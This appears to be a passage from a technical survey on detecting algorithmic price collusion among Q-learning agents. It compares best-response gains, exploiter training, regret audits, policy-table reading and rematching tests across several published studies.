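Suppose two firms have settled on a price of 1.78, where each earns 0.322 per period. If one firm charges less than 1.70, the other responds by charging 1.47 for one period; otherwise it stays at 1.78. A firm that cuts to 1.62, the best price for a single period, earns 0.354 once and then loses far more than it gained in the price war. If it cuts to 1.70 instead, its rival doesn't respond, so it can earn 0.344 every period, about 6.6 percent more than at 1.78.

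An evaluator who forced only the cut to 1.62 would miss this. Trying every price once from the settled state might not help either. Suppose the firm's own table makes it charge 1.97 for one period after any shallow cut, before it returns to 1.78. A cut to 1.70 would then gain 0.021 at first and lose 0.083 afterwards, so it looks unprofitable, as does every other single change from the settled prices. But once it has cut to 1.70, the firm would profit by charging 1.70 again in the next period instead of 1.97. Checking all 225 states would reveal that change, as would checking the Bellman equation.

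### How close trained pairs come to best replies

Calvano and colleagues compared each trained policy with the best reply to the rival's frozen policy. They measured the percentage of profit that a firm forgoes by not playing a best reply, which they call its "Q-loss". In their main experiment, both firms were playing best replies on the path in 50.5 percent of sessions, and the mean loss on the path was 0.2 percent. No combination of α and β gave a mean loss above 1.2 percent. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could do little to exploit the trained algorithms.

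The equilibrium share depended heavily on how prices had settled. It was 69 percent when both firms charged the same constant price, 66 percent when they charged different constant prices, 29 percent for cycles of two periods, and under 3 percent for longer cycles. Some of the failures may be trivial. Calvano and colleagues note that the ideal price often falls between two prices on the grid, and that a firm may have chosen the wrong one of the two.

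The policies did worse in states off the path. The mean loss over all 225 states was 1.8 percent, and very few pairs played best replies in every state. Calvano and colleagues found that both firms played best replies in about 5 to 30 percent of states, depending on α and β.

A high share of sessions reaching an equilibrium does not by itself indicate collusion, because an equilibrium can be competitive. The share was 18 percent with three firms and 72 percent with four, although the four firms earned less profit above the Nash level. In the runs without memory, where prices were close to competitive, only 27 percent of sessions reached an equilibrium. A near miss counts as a failure, however little profit is at stake.

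Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, used a measure that covers the whole future plan. In his market two firms sell identical products and take turns to set prices, and each algorithm sees only its rival's current price. He divided the discounted profit that an algorithm expected from its chosen price by the most it could earn against the rival's frozen policy:

$$\Gamma_i = \frac{Q_i(p_i, p_j)}{\max_p Q_i^*(p, p_j)}$$

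Here Q is the algorithm's learned table and Q* is the exact table. Klein computed Q* by holding the rival fixed and repeating the update for every entry until the numbers stopped changing. If Γ is 1 for both firms, they are in a Nash equilibrium. With seven possible prices, average optimality was about 97 percent, and 667 of 1,000 runs ended in equilibria with profits above the competitive benchmark. Of these, 241 reached the joint monopoly profit.

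With 25 prices there were almost no equilibria. Prices typically fell in small steps and then jumped back up, and the same firm always made the costly jump. The other firm, which earned more, was generally playing a best reply. An evaluator who tested only that firm would have reported an equilibrium.

The numerator of Klein's ratio is the algorithm's own estimate of its future profit, which may be out of date. Klein notes that the ratio is reliable only once exploration or the learning rate has fallen far enough. The gain g defined above avoids this problem by using the profit that the frozen policy actually earns.

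For the fifteen-price market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan for each of their 2,048 trained firms. A one-period undercut rarely paid, but the best plan gained 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 firms were playing an exact best reply, and both firms were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

These gains are large for this market. If both firms charge 1.78 and one of them could undercut the other forever without any response, it would gain just under 10 percent. An average of 17.5 percent therefore suggests that many rivals not only failed to punish the deviation but made it more profitable. Their tables probably contain states in which they charge unusually high prices, and the best plan steers them into those states. Pairs with unequal prices also raise the average, because the firm with the higher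 price has more to gain from undercutting.

To separate these effects, an evaluator could solve the problem a second time with the rival held at its settled price. If the firm gains more against the rival's real policy than against the fixed price, the rival's responses are helping the firm that deviates. Reporting the gain from simple plans, such as a permanent cut to each lower price, would also be useful. A real firm might find such a plan by chance, whereas the optimal plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's table, including entries that the rival hardly ever used in training.

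### Why the published losses disagree

A mean loss of 0.2 percent and a mean gain of 17.5 percent can't both describe the same quantity in the same kind of pair. In the five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained to the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4 percent, so the training regime seems to explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Five pairs is a small sample, but the loss in the 2020 experiment had a mean of 0.2 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the ten firms in these pairs would not average a 10.4 percent gain if they were drawn from that distribution.

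The measure is the more likely explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read Q-loss as the most a firm could gain by changing a single price on the path and then returning to its own policy. The 2020 article partly supports this reading. Calvano and colleagues write that fixing the rival's policy produces "a system of linear equations" for the true table, but the Bellman equation contains a maximum, so it is not linear. The equations become linear only if the firm's own later prices are also fixed, and they then give the value of one change followed by the old policy.

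Other passages support the opposite reading. The equation the article refers to does contain the maximum, and the article describes the resulting strategies as best responses. The online appendix defines Q-loss as the percentage gap between what a best response could earn and what the trained policy earns, which is the full gain. An earlier draft, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, also refers to the potential gain from a "true best response" and puts it at 1 percent for algorithms that were not already playing one.

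The numbers fit the one-step reading better. A firm's total gain from a long plan is the discounted sum of its one-step improvements, each measured against going back to its old policy. At δ = 0.95, the discount weights add up to 20. For example, if both firms in the two-price game always charge the high price, undercutting once raises a firm's discounted profit by 0.45 percent, and undercutting forever raises it by 20 times as much, or 9 percent.

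By the same arithmetic, a total gain of 17.5 percent requires an average one-step improvement of about 0.9 percent, and a gain of 10.4 percent requires about 0.5 percent. If Q-loss is a one-step measure, the 2020 mean of 1.8 percent over all states is well above both averages, so either gain is possible. The low figure on the path would then show only that a firm can't gain much with its first move.

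The results for forced price cuts support the same conclusion. For pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, the appendix lists nine one-period cuts, each of which lost money in 96 to 99 percent of cases. If the exceptions were independent, about 65 percent of pairs would have no profitable cut for either firm. Among all sessions with a shared constant price, the reported share in equilibrium is 69 percent. Nearly every pair without a profitable one-period cut therefore seems to have counted as an equilibrium, as expected from a one-step check. This evidence is rough, since the exceptions probably cluster in the same pairs.

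The texts don't make clear whether the Q-loss routine is a one-step measure or a full best-response measure, but a short test could settle it. Calvano and colleagues' *Data and Code* archive (2020) makes the experiment's programs public, so someone could run the routine on a hand-made pair of strategies in which both firms charge 1.78 in every state. A one-step measure would return about 0.5 percent, and a full best-response measure nearly 10 percent.

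Until someone does this, the claim that about half of the sessions were equilibria is uncertain. If Q-loss is a one-step measure, those sessions have no profitable single change on the path, but many may still have a profitable longer plan. If it is the full measure, two teams got very different results from nearly the same experiment, and one of them probably made an error. Either way, the gains that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that a clever opponent could hardly exploit these algorithms.

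These gains fit well with their own conclusion that high prices survive because nobody tries the profitable deviations. How much the threats contributed is harder to determine. A threat can deter every one-period price cut and still fail against a plan that a computer has optimised for one particular table. A positive gain therefore shows that the pair is not in equilibrium, but it does not rule out that punishment helped keep prices high.

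### When the policy is too large to solve

An evaluator can't list the states of a neural network that reads a long price history, but can instead freeze the network's learning and train a new algorithm, often called an exploiter, against it. Freezing the rival makes the exploiter's environment stable again, and Klein notes that a single Q-learning algorithm converges to a best response in a stable environment.

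After training, the evaluator freezes the exploiter too and measures its profit starting from the state where the original pair had settled. Starting elsewhere could give the exploiter a favourable position that it would have had to sacrifice profit to reach. Its gain over the original policy is a lower bound on the true best-response gain. A positive gain therefore shows that a profitable deviation exists, but the absence of one is inconclusive, because the rival may be unexploitable or the exploiter may have trained badly.

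Testing the exploiter on solved cases helps to tell these apart. In the two-price game, a working exploiter should gain 9 percent against a rival that always charges the high price and nothing against win-stay-lose-shift. The evaluator can also run it against fifteen-price tables for which the exact gain is known and record how much of that gain it recovers. Several runs with different starting points and exploration schedules are better than one long run. The exploiter should observe everything that the rival's policy uses, since a rival that remembers ten periods may be exploitable only by an algorithm that remembers them too.

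Courthoud tested for collusion by holding one algorithm's policy fixed and retraining the other. He reasoned that an algorithm able to learn a reward-punishment scheme should also be able to learn to exploit one. The retrained algorithm found a more profitable strategy when the pair had been colluding, but not when they had been pricing competitively.

Courthoud's test treats a profitable deviation as a sign of collusion, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat it as a sign that deterrence is incomplete. In the two-price game, two win-stay-lose-shift firms already play best replies to each other, so retraining one of them would not raise its profit, and the test would miss the most robust reward-punishment scheme in the game. It would also flag two firms that always charge the high price, even though neither would punish the other for undercutting. The test detects high prices that a firm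 could exploit by deviating, so it misses collusion in which the threat of punishment makes every deviation unprofitable.

Competitive pairs can also fail this test by a small margin. In Calvano and colleagues' runs without memory, at least one firm had a profitable deviation in nearly three-quarters of sessions, but the mean loss from not deviating was only 1.3 percent. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance how large a gain counts as a failure.

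These tests give different results for Courthoud's self-punishing algorithms, which saw only their own past prices. A forced one-period price cut loses money because the firm's own policy then punishes it. But the frozen rival can't see the firm's prices, so it can't react to them. If both firms have settled on 1.78, the firm could switch to a policy that undercuts the rival forever and gain nearly 10 percent. Both an exact best response and an exploiter would reveal that the self-punishment works only while the firm keeps its original policy.

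Courthoud acknowledges that retraining is impractical in a real market because it is expensive for the firms and every other algorithm would have to keep its policy fixed during the test. He therefore proposed retraining on one firm's recent records of prices, profits and changes of state, and found that this led to the same conclusions. This version assumes that the records accurately show how rivals will respond. If exploration ended long ago, the records contain hardly any deviations, so the retrained algorithm has almost no data on how rivals respond to them. Records from the exploratory period contain more deviations, but the rival was still changing its policy then.

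### Auditing logged prices for regret

A regulator may have price records but no access to the algorithms that set the prices. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang have proposed auditing such records for calibrated regret, which measures what a seller could have gained by systematically replacing one price with another.

The calculation needs an estimate of demand at prices the seller did not charge. If both firms have charged 1.925 in every period, their records contain no information about sales at any other price. Under the proposal, the seller's algorithm must try enough other prices to supply the data needed to show low regret.

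The audit also holds the rival's prices fixed, so it leaves out any punishment. The table compares the three measures for pairs of identical policies in the two-price game. All figures are for δ = 0.95, and regret is a share of the profit per period.

| Policy of both firms | Gain from one period at the other price, then back to the policy | Gain from the best plan | Regret in the price records |
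|---|---|---|---|
| Always high (CCCC) | +0.45% | +9.0% | 9.0% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC) | −1.2% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Grim trigger (CDDD) | −32% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Always low (DDDD) | −2.4% | 0 | 0 |

The three pairs with high prices produce identical records, so no calculation from the records alone could tell them apart. This isn't a problem for a regulator who wants to catch high prices whatever their cause. An evaluator who wants to know the cause needs the frozen policies, or at least the ability to train an exploiter against them. When regret is high, a large gain from the best plan suggests missed opportunities, while no gain means that the rival's responses make every deviation unprofitable.

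## Reading the learned policy

Forced deviations and best-response calculations both treat a frozen policy as an opponent to play against. But a Q-learning policy is also a table that an evaluator can read directly, and in the two-price game the whole table can be summarized in four letters.

### The letter that holds the threat

The second letter of a policy gives the firm's price after it charged the high price and its rival undercut it. If both policies begin with CD and both firms are charging the high price, no deviation is profitable at δ = 0.95, whatever the last two letters are. A firm that undercuts gains T − R = 0.0304. Its rival then charges the low price, so the firm earns at most P in the next period, a loss of at least R − P = 0.1146. It can't undercut again until its rival returns to the high price, and then the same loss follows.

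Four policies begin with CD, which makes sixteen such pairs. Den Boer and colleagues count only two of them as equilibria, grim trigger against itself and win-stay-lose-shift against itself, because they require best replies in every state. They also allow for a rival that still picks a random price with probability ε, and therefore charges the wrong one with probability ε/2. Rearranged, their condition for win-stay-lose-shift is

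$$\delta(1-\varepsilon)\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(R-P)-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(T-S)\right] > \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(T-R)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(P-S).$$

The right side is the average gain from undercutting now, and the left side is the discounted loss in the next period. Randomness raises the gain, because an undercut also protects the firm when its rival happens to charge the low price. It also lowers the loss, because the rival punishes less reliably. Without random prices, the gain is 0.0304 and the loss before discounting is 0.1146. At ε = 0.292 they are 0.0413 and 0.0435, so a δ of 0.95 is only just high enough.

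The conditions give these minimum values of δ:

| Chance of a random price (ε) | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | Impossible |

Always-defect is an equilibrium throughout. This is why grim trigger became one only at period 6,633, and win-stay-lose-shift only at period 12,308, in the runs by den Boer and colleagues.

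By then the algorithms had few chances left to find it. Most policies still charged the low price everywhere, so both firms had to pick the high price at random in the same period, several times, before it could look better. These joint random picks happened about once in 47 periods at period 12,308, and about once in 12,000 by period 40,000, around the end of the main shift to win-stay-lose-shift.

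### Where the two-price runs ended

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to count pairs of policies, then ran the same set-up again to count one firm's policies.

| Policy | Both firms use it | Firm 1 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 41% | 43% |
| Grim trigger | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Always-defect | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Anything else | About 53% | 48.1% |

Both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. The two collusive pairs could account for at most about 43 percentage points of this, even if they charged it constantly. The other 32 must come from the runs that ended in no equilibrium, so both firms charged the high price roughly 60 percent of the time in those runs.

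Den Boer and colleagues conclude that collusive equilibria don't support a substantial part of the high pricing. This is correct under their definition, but some of the 53 percent may involve threats that deter deviation. For example, two firms that both play CDCC deter every deviation from joint high prices, although they respond badly after a mistake. Pairs with only one win-stay-lose-shift firm can't explain much of the remainder, since the 43 and 41 percent figures imply that such pairs make up at most about 4 percent of runs. A count of all 256 pairs would show how many policies begin with CD, but the published shares cover only the three equilibria.

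More exploration made collusive equilibria more common, up to a point. In another set of runs at the same settings, 46 percent ended in one of the two collusive equilibria. The share rose to 54 and 55 percent when exploration faded ten and a hundred times more slowly, respectively, and fell to 16 percent when it faded ten times faster. Too little exploration therefore explains part of the failure to reach a collusive equilibrium, but 45 percent of runs still didn't reach one at the slowest rate.

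### Evidence that algorithms learn conditional strategies

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, found conditional strategies more often in a market with six prices, from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers buy from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less, and the firms have no costs. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Werner trained pairs of algorithms 1,000 times at each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, then classified the learned policies.

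Across all combinations, 34 percent of two-firm runs ended in some version of win-stay-lose-shift. Another 19 percent used other one-period punishments, and 31 percent punished for longer. Only 9 percent charged high prices without punishment. None of the runs ended in grim trigger, which was also rare in the two-price runs, probably because a single random price permanently ends cooperation under that strategy.

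Too little exploration is less likely to explain the results at one setting. There, half of all choices were still random after 69 million periods, compared with about 173,000 periods in the main 2020 experiment, and the table was much smaller. The average price still reached 3.975. The agents learned win-stay-lose-shift in 39 percent of these runs and policies without punishment in only 2 percent.

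Werner also ranked the results, and all 100 of the best two-firm algorithms had learned the same win-stay-lose-shift policy. The ranking multiplies a policy's average expected profit over all states by the share of states in which it is a best reply. Werner chose this score to favour algorithms that recover from deviations, which puts grim trigger at a disadvantage because it earns low profits in most states. These 100 runs are the top scorers out of ten million, so the 34 percent is a better guide to what an ordinary run learns.

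A proof shows one way in which Q-learning can arrive at this policy. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study self-play, in which two players choose from the same Q-table. In their simplest case there is no exploration, both players start by defecting, and the table initially favours defection in every state. In the two-price market, with δ = 0.95, their other conditions become:

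- The starting estimate for the high price after (D,D) lies between 4.46 and 5.57.
- The starting estimate for the high price after (C,C) lies between 5.58 and 6.75, and exceeds the estimate for the low price after (D,D).

Learning then passes through three phases.

1. Both players charge the low price, and its estimate after (D,D) falls towards P/(1 − δ) = 4.46. It eventually drops below the estimate for the high price.
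2. The players now charge the high price after (D,D) but still charge the low price after (C,C), so they alternate between the two. This policy, DDDC, is called lose-shift. The estimate for the low price after (C,C) falls until the high price overtakes it.
3. Both players charge the high price after (C,C) as well. They have reached win-stay-lose-shift and stay there.

The two players always choose the same price, so (C,D) and (D,C) never occur. The letters that make up the threat, a low price after either of those outcomes, are left over from the starting table. Neither player has ever used the threat or suffered from it, yet the final pair is an equilibrium in which undercutting is unprofitable. An evaluator would find a working threat in the final policy, but would see from a log of updates that training never changed it. A claim that the agents *learned* to punish therefore needs evidence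 of both what the policy does and how it arose.

When the players explore a little, the proof bounds how far the rarely used estimates can move. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the theorem guarantees either win-stay-lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability. The standard starting values in the two-price market fail the theorem's conditions, because the estimate for the high price after (C,C) starts at 4.555. Without exploration, two players with these values would get stuck in the alternation of phase 2, so the runs by den Boer and colleagues must have reached win-stay-lose-shift by a different route, with the help of random choices.

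Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, for evidence on two separate learners. Those learners switched between strategies but mostly played win-stay-lose-shift, and their cooperation depended on a high weight on future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate.

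Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network against itself. It first learned to cooperate after (C,D) and began to defect there only at around iteration 6,000, so in this case the punishing response did develop during training.

### Reaction functions

Listing every pair of policies soon becomes impossible. With three prices there are nine states, so each firm has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible policies, and there are about 387 million pairs.

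Eschenbaum and Meylahn work with a complete list of 101 equilibria for a three-price game. Nobody can produce such a list for a game with fifteen prices, so an evaluator has to look for patterns in the table.

A reaction function is one slice of the learned policy. It fixes the firm's own last price at the settled level and gives the firm's next price for each of the fifteen prices its rival might have charged. In the two-price game, the slice for a firm that last charged the high price is the first two letters of its policy.

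Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used rank correlation to compare 2,048 learned reaction functions with the static best response. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists rise in the same order and −1 if one rises as the other falls. The correlations averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. They conclude that the policies contain no best-response logic away from the settled prices.

The static best response is a poor yardstick for a threat, because it is what a firm would charge if it ignored the future. Known rules show the problem. For a firm settled on 1.78, the tenth of the fifteen prices, the correlations work out as follows:

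| Rule | Rank correlation with the static best response |
|---|---|
| Charge the static best response | 1 |
| Copy the rival's last price | 1 |
| Charge the Nash price if the rival went below 1.78, otherwise 1.78 | 0.85 |
| Charge the Nash price after any departure from 1.78 | 0.12 |
| Always charge 1.78 | Undefined |

A low score counts against a rule that punishes only price cuts, but not against one that punishes every departure, which would also fit the price wars that followed forced price rises. Still, 0.18 is weak support for such a rule too, because reaction functions filled with random prices would score zero on average. The scores of 2,048 such functions would typically range from about −0.76 to 0.76, almost as widely as those of the trained ones.

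A more useful check is whether the rival's response is low enough to cancel the gain from undercutting. If both firms charge 1.775, the best one-period undercut gains 0.031. At δ = 0.95, the undercutting firm loses more than this if its rival charges about 1.63 or lower for one period and both firms then return to 1.775. This holds even if the undercutting firm chooses its best price during the punishment. The evaluator can draw a line at 1.63 across the reaction function and count the undercuts that trigger a response below it.

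### Heat maps and visit counts

A heat map shows the whole table, with the firm's own last price on one axis, its rival's on the other, and the next price shown by colour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe their learned maps as "salt-and-pepper", with no interpretable pattern except at the settled prices. They attribute this to entries that still hold their starting values or reflect only a few samples.

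A table entry changes only when the firm charges that price in that state. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry's starting value still has a weight of 85 percent after one update, 44 percent after five and 4 percent after twenty. Entries with few updates therefore mostly reflect the researcher's initial values. Each update also uses the highest estimate in the next state, so initial values that remain in other entries can affect it too.

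Even after twenty updates, a profit estimate is still noisy. Against a rival that prices at random, a firm earns an average of 0.3139 per period at a price of 1.58 and 0.3122 at 1.62. Profit in a single period at 1.58 ranges from 0.19 to 0.42, depending on the rival's price. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate has a random error of about 0.02, more than ten times the difference in average profit between the two prices. Neighbouring cells on the map can therefore easily end up with different prices for no strategic reason.

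Visit counts help separate such cells from well-trained ones. The evaluator logs every update to every entry and the exploration rate at the time, because later updates are made against a more predictable rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe visits concentrating around the settled path as exploration fades, but report no counts.

A rough calculation for the 2020 settings suggests that training neglects some entries much more than others. This assumes that a rival becomes predictable at ε = 0.292 and that the pair has already found its final price. From then on, random choices by both firms reach a typical entry less than once. But whenever the rival alone picks a random price, play reaches a state covered by the firm's reaction function. Each price the firm might try there gets roughly 40 further random trials, and its preferred response gets several thousand updates. The part of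 the map containing the immediate threat may therefore be well trained even if the map as a whole is mostly noise.

### Following the policy from state to state

Because a heat map shows only single responses, Eschenbaum and Meylahn draw an arrow from each state to the next and look for bottlenecks, which are states that many others pass through on their way back to the settled prices. When both firms play win-stay-lose-shift, an undercut by either firm leads through (D,D) before prices return to (C,C). When both play CCCC, every state leads straight back to (C,C).

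They trained fifteen-price pairs and found that higher profits correlated with stronger bottlenecks (0.73 at δ = 0.95). In runs with a profit gain above 0.8, the median bottleneck lay on the return path of 223 of 224 possible states. They interpret this as the kind of structure that punishment produces. If so, the maps are more ordered than their speckled appearance suggests.

However, chance can produce bottlenecks just as strong. In about half of all possible maps of 225 states in which every state leads to one fixed pair of prices, a single state lies on the return path of at least 223 of the other 224. A strong bottleneck distinguishes a table from a competitive policy that returns at once, but not from a random table with one resting point. Eschenbaum and Meylahn treat it as a screen rather than a finding of collusion, and note that it may reflect an arbitrary response in a rarely visited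 state.

Adding prices to the graph makes it more informative. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) coloured each state by its profits in example runs with four prices. When both firms updated their prices simultaneously, deviations led through a central low-profit state and back to a high-profit one. A clustering program could also separate trained pairs' reactions to price cuts from those of untrained pairs, so training produced a common pattern. But that pattern includes the recovery as well as the price cut, so it doesn't isolate a threat.

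### Punishment rules built by hand

A positive control puts a known punishment rule into the same table to check whether the evaluator's methods find it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two controls. The forgiving rule, described earlier, charges the Nash price only after the rival has priced below a threshold. The grim rule has the same trigger but then keeps charging the Nash price. It can punish permanently with a one-period memory because the firm's own last price records that punishment has begun. When a scripted rival undercut for five periods and then stopped, the grim rule never returned to the high price.

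Both rules produce clean blocks of colour on a heat map. The forgiving map has two bands, divided at the threshold for the rival's price. The grim map has a single high-price block, where the firm's own last price was above Nash and the rival's was above the threshold. The two rules give the same response at the settled price, so a reader has to look at the rest of the map to see whether the firm forgives.

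The control shows that the table can hold a punishment rule, but not that Q-learning can find one or that a working threat must look orderly. Suppose that two firms have settled on a price of 1.78 and use a fifteen-price version of win-stay-lose-shift. Each firm has nine lower prices available, so punishing every one-period undercut and returning to 1.78 involves only 20 of the 225 states: eighteen that follow an undercut, one in which both firms charge the low price, and the settled state.

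An evaluator could fill the other 205 states with random prices. The map would look random, but every one-period undercut would still meet the same punishment, while a longer plan might profit by steering the rival into the random states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this combination in their trained pairs. This noisy version is a harder and more useful control than the clean one, because a method that can't distinguish it from a random table can't rule out a threat in a trained table.

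## Changing the opponent

Most published evidence on punishment comes from agents tested with the partner they trained with. When one firm undercuts and the other cuts its price in return, each agent may be following a rule it would apply to any rival. Or the two policies may work only with each other, because each agent learned from the states its partner produced. Both cases can produce the same prices within the pair, however many deviations an evaluator forces.

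A frozen table gives the same next price in a given state whoever the rival is. If it gives 1.47 after a rival has cut from 1.78 to 1.62, it will also do so against a rival it did not train with. The rival affects what happens next, including whether the two firms return to high prices. Changing the opponent therefore tests how well the rule works outside the training pair, since the rule itself is already in the table.

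### Two procedures

Rematching pairs agents from separate runs that have never met:

1. Train many pairs with the same settings but different random seeds, then freeze all the policies.
2. Pair an agent from one run with an agent from another.
3. Let the new pair play from each of the 225 states until prices settle or repeat, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the original pairs, so that the comparison covers the same starting states.
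5. Report separately what happens when play starts from the prices the agents had settled on.

The other procedure replaces the partner with a hand-written rule, such as always charging the Nash price, always charging the monopoly price, or grim trigger. The grim-trigger opponent must start from a state in which both firms charged its high price. From a random state, it would usually detect a defection immediately and charge the Nash price forever, like the constant-Nash opponent.

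The two-price game illustrates what can be learned from each opponent. The table lists the prices an agent charges when it starts after both firms have charged the high price.

| Agent's policy | Opponent always charges the low price | Opponent always charges the high price | Grim-trigger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high (CCCC) | High forever | High forever | High forever |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC) | Alternates between high and low | High forever | High forever |
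| Grim trigger (CDDD) | High once, then low forever | High forever | High forever |
| Always-defect (DDDD) | Low forever | Low forever | Low forever |

Only the opponent that always charges a low price distinguishes the two punishing policies from CCCC. The grim-trigger opponent cannot distinguish them because it tests whether the agent maintains an existing high-price arrangement, and CCCC does that too.

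### Rematching while learning continues

In their 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, turning exploration off but leaving learning on. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, which they took to confirm that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific". At first the algorithms kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners. Then profits recovered, and learning ended in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken. The final profit gain was somewhat lower than before the change of partners, but turning exploration back on restored the original level.

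The recovery may have happened because the agents kept something from training that helped them coordinate with a stranger, or because Q-learning raises prices from almost any starting table. A suitable control would let pairs of agents with random tables learn for the same length of time.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, ran a similar comparison. They matched agents from different training runs and let them learn for 10,000 periods at a learning rate of 0.5. Agents that had colluded with their training partners reached a profit gain of about 0.70. Pairs that started from random tables reached about 0.65, so earlier training added little. These runs used optimistic starting values, which can raise prices without any threat, and collusion was weaker with pessimistic values. High prices after relearning are therefore poor evidence that either agent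 kept a strategy from its earlier training.

### Rematching frozen agents

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) also switched learning off. They used the market of the 2020 experiment with 20 prices instead of 15, and trained 250 pairs of agents at each of eight cost levels. Agents playing their training partners had an average profit gain between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. When they played agents they had not trained with, from a random starting state, average profits fell to about the Nash level and did not recover with longer play. High profits returned only when the agents could learn again, and this took many periods.

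Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test on the original 15-price grid. Across 2,000 random matchings, the average price index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. If both firms charged that price steadily, their profit gain would be about 22 percent, close to the 20 percent that Calvano and colleagues saw before relearning.

Agents can average near the Nash price without playing Nash. In the rematched pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, many prices were at the bottom of the grid and the rest were spread widely above it. Such a mix can reduce one firm's profit. If one firm charges 1.43 and the other 1.62, the average price is above Nash, but the higher-priced firm earns only 0.185, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. In a smaller test with 12 trained pairs, Luo and colleagues found that most randomly matched policies earned less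 than the competitive profit over the first 100 periods.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso overstate their result when they conclude that nothing the agents learned carries over to new opponents. Two random tables would produce an average price of about 1.70, well above the trained agents' 1.53, so the trained agents evidently brought a tendency to charge low prices in unfamiliar states. This tendency could come from a learned punishment or from estimates left over from early training.

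Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the collapse occurred because agents from different runs aimed at different prices. They matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, and the average index was still only 0.138. They conclude that the agents lack a shared way back to the high price.

This result depends on where play starts. Suppose the two firms settled on 1.78 in both runs. A mixed pair that starts at 1.78 stays there, because both tables give 1.78 as the next price. The collapse must therefore come from the other 224 starting states, where the two tables were never fitted to each other.

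Eschenbaum and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of agents that had settled on the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every state, while the other had several possible end points. The pairs also responded differently to a forced price cut. When the researchers combined one agent from each pair, play could end at several points, and they did not identify any of them as the original high price. By the argument above, this result can only apply to play that starts away from that price.

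### Joint policy correlation

Computer scientists had described the same problem before anyone rematched pricing agents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called it joint policy correlation. They trained several pairs that differed only in their random seed, then let every first player play with every second player. They put the average rewards in a matrix, with one row for each first player and one column for each second player. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold strangers. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the proportional loss from changing partners is

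$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues trained agents to play several games, including laser tag, in which players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with beams of light. On a small map, agents earned an average reward of 30.44 with the partners they had trained with and 20.03 with partners they had not trained with, a loss of 34 percent. On another map, the loss was 72 percent. In a game where the players only collected apples, it was 0.3 percent, presumably because they didn't need to coordinate. When the researchers trained agents against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner, the two laser-tag losses fell to 5.5 and 15 percent.

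Later work on cooperation calls the test cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used it as an easily obtained indication of whether agents might coordinate with people they had never played with.

In a pricing game, a large loss can also arise when both agents are real punishers. Suppose run A produced two firms that aim for a price of 1.78, and run B produced two that aim for 1.70. Each firm charges its target price if, in the previous period, both firms charged that target or both charged 1.47. Otherwise it charges 1.47. This is a fifteen-price version of win-stay-lose-shift. Within its own run, each firm plays a best reply to its partner in every state at δ = 0.95.

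If a firm from run A meets one from run B, they charge 1.78 and 1.70. Each firm's rule treats the difference as a deviation, so both charge 1.47 in the next period. They then return to their targets and set off another punishment. The profit gains are:

| | Second firm from run A | Second firm from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm from run A** | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| **First firm from run B** | 0.38 | 0.71 |

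The diagonal average is 0.79 and the off-diagonal average is 0.38, a loss of about 52 percent. If the firms punished permanently instead, the mixed pairs would charge 1.47 forever and lose the whole profit gain. A total collapse in the mixed pairs can therefore occur even when the threat works within each original pair.

Matching agents by price would remove this conflict, but punishers can disagree in other ways. Two firms may both aim for 1.78 while one punishes at 1.47 and the other at 1.54. If each firm returns to 1.78 only after both have charged its own punishment price, a single stray price could end high pricing permanently. The 0.138 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for pairs with the same price could come from this kind of conflict or from agents with no effective punishment.

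Two policies can be best replies to each other and still do poorly when paired with policies from other training runs. A repeated pricing game has many equilibria, so two runs can easily reach different ones. If prices collapse when policies from different runs are paired, the high prices depended on the specific pairing, but undercutting may still have been unprofitable in the original pair.

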